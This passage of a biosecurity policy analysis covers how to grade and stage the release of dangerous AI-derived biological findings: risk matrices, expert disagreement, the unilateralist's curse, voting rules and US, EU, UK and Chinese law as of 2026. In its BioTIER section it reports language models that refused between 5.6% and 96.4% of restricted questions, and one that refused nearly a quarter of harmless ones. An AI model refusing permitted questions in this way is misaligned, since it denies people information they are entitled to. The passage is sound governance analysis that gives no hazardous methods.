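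For AI-derived findings, the repeat before publication is probably the most important step, because it is meant to catch hazards that nobody expected when the project began, which an AI system can easily produce. The schedule also assumes a project that lasts months. If an AI agent finishes its work over a weekend, the holder would in practice fill in both forms at the same time, before anything leaves the team.

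### From scores to an action

The answers to the second form lead to a recommendation in five steps:

1. The team scores four likelihood questions from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and four consequence questions from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact").
2. It averages the scores on each scale.
3. It converts the two averages into what the framework calls "anchored" scores.
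4. It looks up the pair of scores in a five-by-five grid, called a risk matrix, to find a risk group.
5. It reads off the action for that group.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
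| Critical | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2. The study falls in the intermediate group, so its researchers would publish the results without the methods or sensitive data sets.

Suppose a university team uses an AI system to work out why a crop disease spreads quickly between fields. The team scores the four likelihood questions 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3, and the consequence questions 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2. It could then share its conclusions with farmers and plant breeders but withhold the procedure and the most sensitive data.

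The action for the critical group is not to do the research, which suits a proposal better than a finding. A team that discovers the danger only in its final assessment has already done the work. RAND's procedure allows for a panel of independent experts in difficult cases, which can recommend against sharing the results at all. For a finding that already exists, the top grade therefore means not sharing it or, at most, giving a private warning.

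The organisation's leaders base their decision mainly on the risk group, but they also read the team's written answers and weigh the benefits.

### What a risk matrix hides

Risk matrices are popular because they replace a difficult judgement with a table lookup. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a well-known critique of them in 2008, and Atanda and colleagues concede that their own matrix has the limitations he discussed.

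The main problem with the matrix is that each box covers a wide range. Likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% can both count as "almost no chance". An event that would kill a million people would then get the same grade at either likelihood, although the expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen) are 100 at 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%.

The range may be wider still. RAND adapted its likelihood scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for expressing probabilities, and cut the directive's seven bands to five by merging the bottom two and the top two. The directive's bottom two bands cover probabilities up to 20%. At that probability, the same event would have 200,000 expected deaths and could still receive the lowest likelihood score.

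Atanda and colleagues advise special care with unlikely but severe events, including calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other such events. This is good advice, and it applies to many of the cases that matter most, because the worst biological findings will usually combine a small chance of misuse with an enormous number of possible deaths. The matrix is least informative for these findings.

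A matrix can also rank two findings in the wrong order. Suppose a consequence score of 4 covers 10,000 to a million deaths. One finding has an 18% chance of causing 900,000 deaths, which is 162,000 expected deaths, and gets a likelihood score of 1. Another has a 25% chance of causing 20,000 deaths, which is 5,000 expected deaths, and gets a likelihood score of 2. The matrix rates the second finding as at least as serious, although the first has about 32 times as many expected deaths.

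Averaging can also hide a single catastrophic consequence score. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, the same as four scores of 2. Averaging likelihoods overstates the chance of success if the questions concern steps that must all succeed. Four independent steps that each have a 50% chance average 50%, but the chance of completing all four is only about 6%. An assessor should look at the separate scores before relying on the average.

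The grid doesn't include benefits, so a result that would speed up a vaccine can get the same scores as one that interests only a few specialists. The leaders have to use their judgement to correct for this.

A direct estimate avoids some of these problems. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how many deaths a year to expect from epidemics started by lone attackers. It gives low, middle and high figures alongside separate estimates from six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. This kind of estimate distinguishes a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance and shows how unsure each person is. But it can be no better than the evidence behind it, which GovAI wants improved, and making one for every project would be a lot of work. A reasonable compromise is to use the matrix for ordinary cases and estimate deaths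 directly whenever any consequence score reaches 4 or 5.

### Grading tools and questions

RAND's procedure grades the information a project produces. An AI tool that can produce thousands of results needs a different assessment, and so does a question put to a chatbot. Participants at the 2025 National Academies workshop listed criteria for computational results, models and tools. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions put to language models.

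| Scheme | What it grades | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND framework | Information from a research project | One of four risk groups |
| National Academies workshop criteria | A computational result, model or tool | No grade, only seven headings to consider |
| BioTIER | A question put to a language model | One of three risk sets |

Other schemes grade training data or set capability thresholds for a company's whole model.

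The workshop's criteria fell into seven groups:

- **Societal benefit**, such as better vaccines or help for underserved populations
- **Predictive power and scope**, meaning how accurate a model is and how widely it applies
- **Technical capability**, especially whether it can design or improve dangerous traits
- **Ease of use**, including how much expertise a user needs and how easily someone could make the design physically
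- **Oversight, provenance and access**, meaning who built the tool, where its data came from and who can obtain it
- **Potential for misuse**, including which attackers might want it and how cheaply they could do harm
- **Disproportionate impacts** on particular groups of people

The list fills some gaps in RAND's matrix by starting with benefits and including ease of use, which matters much more for a tool than for a single result. Several people at the workshop thought a program packaged so that anyone can run it could be riskier than the same program posted as untidy code. But the participants did not say how much weight to give each of the seven headings, so two assessors could work through them all and reach opposite conclusions.

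Workshop participants repeatedly suggested letting most research through quickly and sending a project for deeper review if the answer to any of a few key questions was "yes". RAND's first form opens with a similar question, but the workshop's sample questions were more specific. A researcher who doesn't know what an information hazard is can still say whether a model could make a disease more virulent.

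The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also covers finished tools. Marshall and colleagues say it considers a tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. But Chan and colleagues think developers and policymakers have not yet set clear, consistent boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities.

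BioTIER is a set of 542 test questions that 15 specialists wrote to check whether language models refuse the right things. Each question belongs to one of three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 questions on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for general users, and even biosecurity researchers would need extra vetting.
- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) has 149 questions. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
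- **Related Biology** has 144 questions that models should always answer. Some are harmless questions about alarming subjects, which test whether a model can tell the difference.

If a finding began as a model's answer to a question, the three sets give a quick first check on how worrying it is. They can't replace a grade for the finding itself, because a wrong answer to a very dangerous question may be useless, and a design tool may return something hazardous in response to an innocent request. BioTIER records whether a model supplied what the user wanted, but not whether the answer was accurate.

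In the test, the 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 restricted questions. Only 10 of those questions drew consistent refusals from every model. Much of this gap reflects how hard each developer has tried to restrict its models, rather than disagreement about what is dangerous. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, mainly those closest to the boundary, so even a developer that takes the problem seriously has trouble with borderline questions.

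### Designs that nobody can safely test

For an untested AI design, the biggest uncertainty in the likelihood score is whether the design works. As Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out, nobody can make a suspected weapon just to test it. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that develops protein models, told the workshop that his team uses peaceful tasks instead. If a model is good at designing a harmless protein, it may also be good at designing a harmful one. Such tests give some evidence of the model's ability but very little evidence of whether a particular design works.

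Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested testing risky designs under strict controls in government facilities. Testing would show which designs work, but the results would themselves be dangerous information. An attacker with a thousand untested designs would need to do a great deal of laboratory work to find the one that works, and knowing the test results would let them skip most of it.

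One workshop participant argued that certainty isn't necessary, and that a 50% chance of something highly concerning in a pool of candidates is enough reason to take precautions. A large pool can reach that level even if every design in it is very unlikely to work. If each of 1,000 designs has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

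1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The true figure could be much lower, because designs from the same model may all fail for the same reason. Still, the calculation shows why a holder should grade the whole file as well as each design. The file should usually get a higher grade than any untested design in it and a lower grade than a confirmed design.

The rating method that Twist borrowed from cybersecurity missed some of the risks, partly because the biological designs could not be tested. Scores for software flaws typically depend on things an engineer can check on a spare computer, such as whether an attacker can use the flaw over a network, whether they need a password and how much of the system they would control. For a biological design, the equivalent answers are often guesses. A software score also describes one flaw in a known product, whereas the danger of a biological result can depend on what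 other people have published.

### Harmless pieces that combine

Suppose one study shows how to get from A to B, and a later study shows how to get from B to C. Neither may look dangerous alone. A workshop participant suggested that whoever assesses the later study should consider whether getting from A to C would be dangerous. Similarly, a burglar could combine one website that lists the houses on a street with a spare key outside and another that describes where people on that street usually hide their keys.

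Most participants saw a significant risk that a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous capability. Oversight usually deals with one project at a time, so this can happen without any single step triggering a review. AI increases the risk because it can find and connect results scattered across thousands of papers, so results that were safe because they were obscure may not stay safe.

RAND's opening question covers part of this problem, since a project that completes a dangerous chain would "amplify" an existing hazard. But assessors can only consider work they know about. Two companies could each hold one half of a dangerous method, give their own half a low grade and publish in the same month. A low grade can also become outdated when someone else publishes the missing piece, and by then the earlier paper can't be made private again.

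An assessor also can't worry about every possible combination, because nearly any result in biology could contribute to something harmful. Some participants proposed looking for "game-changing" information that makes it much easier to turn a digital design into a dangerous physical product. A workable test along these lines is whether the result supplies a step that is missing from the public record and that likely attackers couldn't supply for themselves. An assessor using this test would clear a result that only repeats a publicly available step, even if its subject is alarming, but would flag a modest-looking result that fills the last gap.

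### How much expert graders disagree

When Twist and Microsoft wrote a paper about flaws in DNA screening, Diggans found that the people who reviewed it for hazardous information held widely different opinions, which tended to follow their personal tolerance for risk. Diggans called for a shared vocabulary and "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. In Sofroniew's experience, by contrast, EvolutionaryScale's outside experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. Those instructions may also have removed the part of the question that people find hardest.

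*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) measures this variation. In 2021, the study recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Between eight and 11 experts assessed each project, using questions adapted from US government guidance. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of the four, although all had raised some concern.

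The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students'. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could count as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

Experts also chose from eight possible safety measures, such as extra training, managing communications or stopping the project. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures on average, which a rough calculation suggests is barely better than chance. Experts recommended about 30% of the measures on average, and two people who each picked 30% at random would agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²), mostly because both would leave out the same measures. Experts and students together split almost evenly on managing communications, the measure closest to a publication decision, recommending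 it in 58 of 100 assessments.

Disagreement on this scale means that a finding's grade can depend on who assesses it. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it. If those eight are typical, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including nobody who wanted to stop it. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance would be 51%.

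These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The experts worked alone, without a review panel's usual discussion, and couldn't ask the project teams questions. The study also used borderline projects, which are harder to judge than most research. But a dangerous AI-derived finding is likely to be borderline too, and its assessors may have even less information.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for AI-derived findings. Atanda and colleagues do not report how closely two people's scores on RAND's forms match. BioTIER can't be used to measure agreement, because its reviewers kept only the questions whose classification they agreed on. Marshall and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds involve subjective judgement.

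Longer questionnaires may not improve judgement much. Students in the iGEM study rated each project after reading about it and again after working through the government's questions, and their ratings did not change significantly. The experts did not take this test, and RAND's questions are different. A detailed questionnaire is more certain to be useful as a record that other people can challenge.

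The iGEM study suggests that such a record would be more useful if assessors explained exactly what harm they have in mind and how it would happen. Others could then see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable. Assessors could also start from the same background information, such as how often projects of a given kind succeed. As a model for deciding how much risk is acceptable, the study cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which picks a very low level of risk that nearly everyone would tolerate and requires enough protection to stay below it.

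Panel members should also form their views privately and share them in full before any discussion, which makes it harder for the most confident person to sway the rest. The holder should keep all the individual scores, not just the average. If the scores fall into different risk groups, the holder can take the more restrictive action for a fixed period and use that time to investigate why the panel members disagree.

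## Who decides, and what governments can require

A grade has no effect until someone acts on it. Many people can stop, delay or change a release, but most can block only one route to publication, and those who know most about a finding rarely know much about attackers. Governments have stronger powers, but they mostly use them on laboratory work and exports, and leave decisions about publishing a computer-based finding to whoever holds it.

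### The people who can stop or shape a release

| Who | What they know | What they can enforce | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Most about the finding, often little about misuse | Everything, until someone else has a copy | Career rewards for publishing |
| University or employer | The project and the people on it | Internal approval and employment rules | Reputation, income and fear of penalties |
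| Funder | The proposal, but often not the final result | Conditions on the money | A wish for visible results |
| AI company | Its own test results and some of what users do with its hosted models | Access to those models, and its own publications | Competition with other companies |
| Journal | The finished paper | Whether that journal prints it | A wish for important papers, and a belief in openness |
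| Preprint server | The finished paper, after a quick check | Whether that server posts it | Pressure to post quickly |
| Code or data host | Usually little about what the files contain | Whether the files stay on that site | The cost of checking |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers, but little about most research | Funding conditions, secrecy, export licences and criminal law | More blame for an attack than for a missed cure |

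Authors make the first decision about publication, often alone. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that researchers are experts in their own work but often don't recognise its risks. Like most biologists, he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, before he joined the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

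Employers can require internal approval, but many have no consistent way of deciding when to give it. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory whose work includes nuclear weapons, said it was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research but lacked the tools and policies to make release decisions systematically. Universities with no security staff are unlikely to be better equipped to make these decisions.

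In 2024 NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact, whose members agree to review proposals for biological risks before funding them. But Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said funders are less able to analyse a model's risks than the researchers who build it. Brase expected government funders to ask research institutions for guidance.

Each group therefore tends to pass the job to another. Journals want someone to assess the risk before a paper reaches them, while funders rely on researchers to do so. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad argued that researchers shouldn't be responsible for creating and running a restricted-access system.

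AI companies often choose who reviews their models and what the reviewers are asked. EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, tests a model itself, then asks outside experts whether it makes harm more likely and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The company then chooses from a set of restrictions, such as limiting access to vetted partners. Nobody outside the company can overrule its decision. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, describes the safeguards on the most capable AI models as mostly voluntary, unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

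Journals have had a common position since 2003, when a group of leading editors agreed that they should sometimes change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighs its benefits. They seem to reject very few papers for this reason. After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers. According to Imperiale, the committee has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. *Science* has published a paper while restricting access to some of its data.

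Many editors also regard openness as part of their job. In *Dual dual-use research of concern*, a 2011 editorial in the *Indian Journal of Medical Research*, Satyanarayana quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's view that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". An editor who rejects a paper has little power to stop its publication, because the authors can keep trying other journals until one accepts it. Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late" to stop dangerous work.

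The biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions and look harder at papers that seem risky. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said the servers need more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". Checks on data are rarer. Gibson said Dryad was the only general-purpose repository that reviews the research and data it publishes. Its staff look for sensitive or private material and can refer authors to repositories with tighter access controls.

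### How a website bypasses them

A small company with private investors could download an open design tool, produce a worrying design and post it on its own website, with only its own judgement as a check before release. No public funder would have set conditions on the work, and no university committee, journal editor or preprint screener would have reviewed it. The tool's developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A web host might remove the page after a complaint, but by then other people may have copied the design.

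AI work often bypasses journals. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many people who develop biological AI tools "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process". Researchers in industry also have less reason than academics to publish in journals. Stricter journal rules alone could therefore push risky results towards places with no review.

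### The unilateralist's curse

Several people or groups may hold the same dangerous finding, and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if each acts on its own judgement, there will be too many releases, because the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. This happens even if every holder cares only about the common good.

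Suppose ten groups independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If 50 groups hold a finding and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With ten groups, keeping the total chance at 5% would require each to make that mistake only about 0.5% of the time, a tenth of the rate allowed for a group that held the finding alone.

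The calculation assumes that the groups' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten would be misled in the same cases, the chance is only 5%. Real groups probably fall in between, since they read the same papers but differ in their tolerance for risk. AI makes the problem worse by increasing the number of groups that have the dangerous method. Ten teams that ask similar models similar questions may get the same dangerous answer within weeks, without knowing about one another.

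The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, a group about to publish something that others have kept quiet about should ask what those others noticed.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages groups from acting alone, and they consider three ways to apply it. The groups could discuss the decision and pool their reasons. If they can't talk, each could take into account that the group most eager to act has probably overestimated the benefits. Or each could defer to what the groups as a whole would decide, even if it still disagrees.

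*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends acting alone and observes that people often cite the curse when they want to stop someone else. That worry is reasonable, because a doctor who reports an outbreak that officials want to hide is also acting alone, and a rule of always deferring would silence that doctor. But a warning about an outbreak can leave out how to cause one. The case for deferring is strongest for the details of a dangerous method, because nobody can take them back once they are published, and waiting a few months for a second opinion usually does much less harm than a wrong decision to publish.

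### When every reviewer has a veto

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite mistake. Suppose ten reviewers check a harmless passage in a paper, each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to it, and the authors cut anything that anyone objects to. The chance of losing the passage is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A paper with 20 such passages would lose 13 of them on average. Adding reviewers increases the loss, even though it seems more careful.

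Something similar happened with the Twist and Microsoft paper on DNA screening. Diggans said the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors remove information until every reviewer is satisfied. This means one reviewer's tolerance for risk can determine what is published, however many people take part, though it doesn't prove that the cuts were wrong.

### Comparing decision rules

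The table applies the same error rates to different rules. Each person has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous finding and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous finding | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten people can release it | 40% | Almost zero |
| One person decides | 5% | 10% |
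| Five people vote, and three must approve | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Ten people vote, and six must approve | Less than 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Any one of ten people can veto it | Almost zero | 65% |

Voting does far better than either extreme, and a panel of five gets most of the benefit. Real votes will do worse because reviewers share sources of error. If the holder's summary leaves out the dangerous detail in one case in 20, a panel that sees only the summary may wrongly approve about 5% of dangerous findings, however many members it has. The panel therefore needs to see the full finding and to have members the holder did not choose.

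A majority can also outvote the only member who understands the problem, such as a virologist who sees a danger that four computer scientists miss. This is the best argument for a veto, but a milder rule can deal with it. An objection could pause the release while the objector explains in writing what harm might follow and another specialist checks the explanation. For ordinary edits, the authors could require at least three of ten reviewers to object before cutting a passage. With the same error rates, the chance of losing a harmless passage then falls from 65% to 7%.

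A vote binds only those who agreed to it. When several organisations hold the same finding, they need a shared body whose advice they all follow. If eight of ten organisations defer to that body and two decide for themselves, the chance that at least one of the two wrongly publishes is still nearly 10%. The body can also make mistakes, and these affect everyone who defers to it.

### The law in December 2026

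Few laws anywhere deal directly with publishing a dangerous biological finding. The closest rules were mostly written for grants, exports, terrorism or AI models.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | What it does to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on high-risk life sciences, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science money | Yes, as a funding condition | Can restrict what grant holders share, but only advises journals |
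| US classification rules | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Yes | Can keep it secret |
| US, EU and UK export controls | Anyone who sends listed technology abroad | Yes | Can require a licence for private sharing, but largely exempt public information |
| US and UK criminal law | Everyone | Yes | Punishes some sharing of weapons information, depending on the person's purpose or knowledge |
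| EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most capable general AI models | Yes | Covers the risks of models, not individual findings |
| China's Biosecurity Law and scientific data rules | Institutions and researchers in China | Yes | Controls risky research and some data before publication |
| World Health Organization framework, 2022 | Governments, scientists, institutions, funders and publishers | No | Recommends weighing the risks before sharing |

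### American rules on federal money

The main American rules are attached to research grants. On 5 May 2025 an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research. That policy was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to review computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, which took more than 14 months.

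The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven broad ways and could seriously harm society. A new national review body must examine any project that might have such a result before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group. If funded work unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

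The policy affects publication in four ways:

- A project's risk plan can include warning journals before submitting a paper, or other limits on sharing. These limits are binding once an agency makes them a condition of the grant.
- Institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. The policy has no test for deciding which information does.
- If a journal asks authors to identify this kind of research, they must describe their precautions and any limits on sharing that came with their funding.
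- Journals "should consider" setting up special reviews. Nothing obliges them to.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Its main rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. This timing makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents, but it is too late to control publication, because a researcher can post a design before anyone proposes to make the agent. The duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security has no stated exception for computational work, so it may still apply to such work at a university that receives federal money. The White House also plans to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

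Much of this system is not yet working. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November, while another gives them 180 days, until January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) among the items to watch for in November. Until NIH sets its requirements, research that it has already identified as potentially dangerous remains on hold.

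Privately funded work is a bigger gap. The 2025 order asked for a strategy within 180 days to cover it, and proposed legislation if officials lacked the powers to do so. The July 2026 policy left the question to a working group and stated that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must at least report such research when someone else pays for it. Those with no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, and warned that failing to do so may affect their chances of future funding.

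The new DNA screening policy is also limited to people with federal grants, who from July 2027 will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* points out that only Congress can extend this requirement to everyone else. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 letter. A screening law would make a published design harder to use but would not affect whether anyone published it.

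### Secrecy, exports and free speech in the United States

Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, the government is supposed to classify federally funded basic research if national security requires control over it. Otherwise, agencies should not restrict its publication unless a statute allows them to. Staged publication often depends on a category of "sensitive" research that is neither classified nor free to publish, and the directive makes such a category hard to justify.

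The July 2026 policy may require a university to withhold unclassified information because its release would compromise national security, but this directive treats classification as the proper way to control such information. The policy does not explain how to reconcile the two. A cautious university is likely to follow the policy, because violating it carries a five-year funding ban.

Classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials generally can't classify a private company's finding. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about them secret from the moment anyone creates it. Biology has no equivalent law. The government can also order inventors to keep an invention secret after they apply for a patent, but inventors can avoid this by not applying.

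US export controls can perversely mean that a researcher might need permission to send a file to one trusted vaccine scientist in another country, but not to post it for the whole world. Sharing certain technical information about listed pathogens with a colleague abroad, or with a foreign colleague inside the United States, may require a government licence. But the main export regulations exempt unclassified information that anyone can get without restriction. Basic research is also exempt, but researchers can lose that exemption by accepting limits on publication for security reasons. A holder who plans to share withheld details with selected foreigners should get legal advice first.

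The US Constitution also limits what officials can do. Courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The judge in that case could rely on the Atomic Energy Act. The government would have no such statute for stopping a biology paper, though it could argue that the danger was just as great.

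Officials have more freedom to set conditions on research they fund, but that freedom has limits. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract term that required Stanford University researchers to get government approval before discussing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. A vague condition on unclassified biology research could face a similar challenge.

It is a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. A scientist who publishes in good faith has neither that intention nor that knowledge, even if a stranger later misuses the paper.

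The law also places limited requirements on AI companies. The Belfer Center finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system to review powerful models before release, require incident reports or stop a release. The government's 30-day early access to certain models is voluntary. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can redact the plans to protect public safety or national security, so this transparency law allows a form of staged publication.

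### Europe, Britain, China and the World Health Organization

No EU law generally requires scientists to get approval before publishing a biological finding. EU export rules cover listed technology, including files sent electronically, but exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. National governments apply these rules and can disagree about what counts as basic research. The Dutch government once required an export licence for a bird flu paper. The EU can also limit who sees sensitive results from research it funds. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but exempts models made solely for scientific research. A specialised biological tool may therefore fall outside the Act.

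The United Kingdom has similar export controls and exemptions. Its terrorism law also makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Parliament made clear in 2019 that academic research can count as a reasonable excuse. Major British research funders ask applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, which gives the funders some influence over people who want grants but none over a company that pays for its own research.

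China relies more on approval before research begins. Its 2021 Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval for it or register it. Data rules from 2018 require authors to give their institution the data from publicly funded work before sending it to a foreign journal with a paper. This lets Chinese institutions check sensitive data, an opportunity many Western universities don't have, but it also lets them suppress embarrassing findings, which can be dangerous in an outbreak.

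The World Health Organization's 2022 framework on responsible use of the life sciences advises governments, institutions, funders and publishers to consider misuse throughout a project, including when they share its results. This advice can help countries without their own rules, but the organisation can't penalise anyone who ignores it. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code from 2021 that Chinese and American universities helped write, also ask scientists to consider misuse when they share results.

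Scientific academies have issued advice for much longer. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a 2005 statement that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. Under this statement, scientists should refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". This advice offers little help with AI-derived findings, which usually have some benefit.

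In the United States, private companies and individuals who work only on computers and publish on their own sites have the fewest duties. The July 2026 policy's funding conditions don't apply to them. The policy also advises institutions without federal money, but only about research with biological agents, which it defines as physical organisms, toxins and materials. That advice doesn't clearly cover a digital design. Criminal law covers these companies and individuals only if they intend harm or knowingly assist it. They can follow the World Health Organization's advice voluntarily, but nobody will check whether they do.

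### The case for a standing review body

Several participants in the National Academies workshop wanted a permanent body to advise on difficult cases. Patangay described how hard it was for a newcomer to find the right help, and Brase wanted decisions that an institution could defend. A permanent body could give both of them a clear place to go. It would also see findings from many sources, so it could notice when two results that look harmless separately would be dangerous together. It could also reduce the unilateralist's curse by telling one group, in confidence, that others have already decided to wait.

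The new American review body will examine laboratory proposals before agencies fund them, so it will not do the job of a publication body, which would examine finished results, including computational ones from private companies. Some of its rules are still useful precedents. Members must have no conflicts of interest, the body must publish an annual report without sensitive details, and it should normally finish a review within 90 days.

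Delay is the most practical objection. Atanda and colleagues report that slow and opaque reviews made earlier US guidance hard to apply, and that few projects went through them. The screen of bioRxiv described earlier would flag about five papers a week. If a review body spent 90 days on each, it would have about 64 under review at any time, from one preprint server alone. The body would need a quick first check that releases most papers within days, and a deadline for the rest. When the deadline passes, the default could be to publish the conclusions but hold back any disputed method for one more fixed period.

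A powerful body could also serve the wrong interests. An AI company might use it to delay a competitor's work, or a security agency might keep useful findings for itself. Politicians could appoint members who share their views on a controversial disease. Fixed terms, members from several professions and public statistics on decisions would reduce these risks. The body should publish its reasons once it is safe.

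The strongest evidence for harm to research comes from existing American policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the July rules, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford, who has long favoured tighter control of risky pathogen work, thinks the policy is so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict.

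The penalties encourage excessive caution. A university can lose five years of funding for missing a dangerous project, but faces no penalty for reporting a harmless one. If a publication body imposed similar penalties, it would receive many harmless papers, and some scientists would avoid the subject. A better policy would make advice easy to get and penalize only people who knowingly hide a serious hazard.

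Poorer countries could lose the most. A laboratory with two scientists and no lawyer will find a long review much harder than a large American university would. If the reviewing body and the withheld details are both in the United States, researchers in a country with an outbreak may have to ask foreigners for information they need urgently. Some may be excluded because of their nationality, whatever their purpose. Countries that share samples and data but can't see the results may also stop sharing. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2007 over a related concern, that companies elsewhere could use them to make vaccines Indonesians might not be able to afford.

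Workshop participants warned against designing rules only around American practice, and Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access controls. Those scientists should also have votes on the review body, and wealthier members should pay for its staff to help small laboratories prepare their cases. During an outbreak, the body should answer researchers in the affected country within days.

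## Setting the order and timing of disclosure

Few dangerous findings should go straight from secret to public. Whoever holds a finding can tell a few people first and more later, and the order matters because disclosure can't be undone. A workable sequence has five steps.

| Step | Who learns about the finding | What they need to know | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the material | Nobody new | Where every copy is | Someone overlooks a copy in a backup or chat log |
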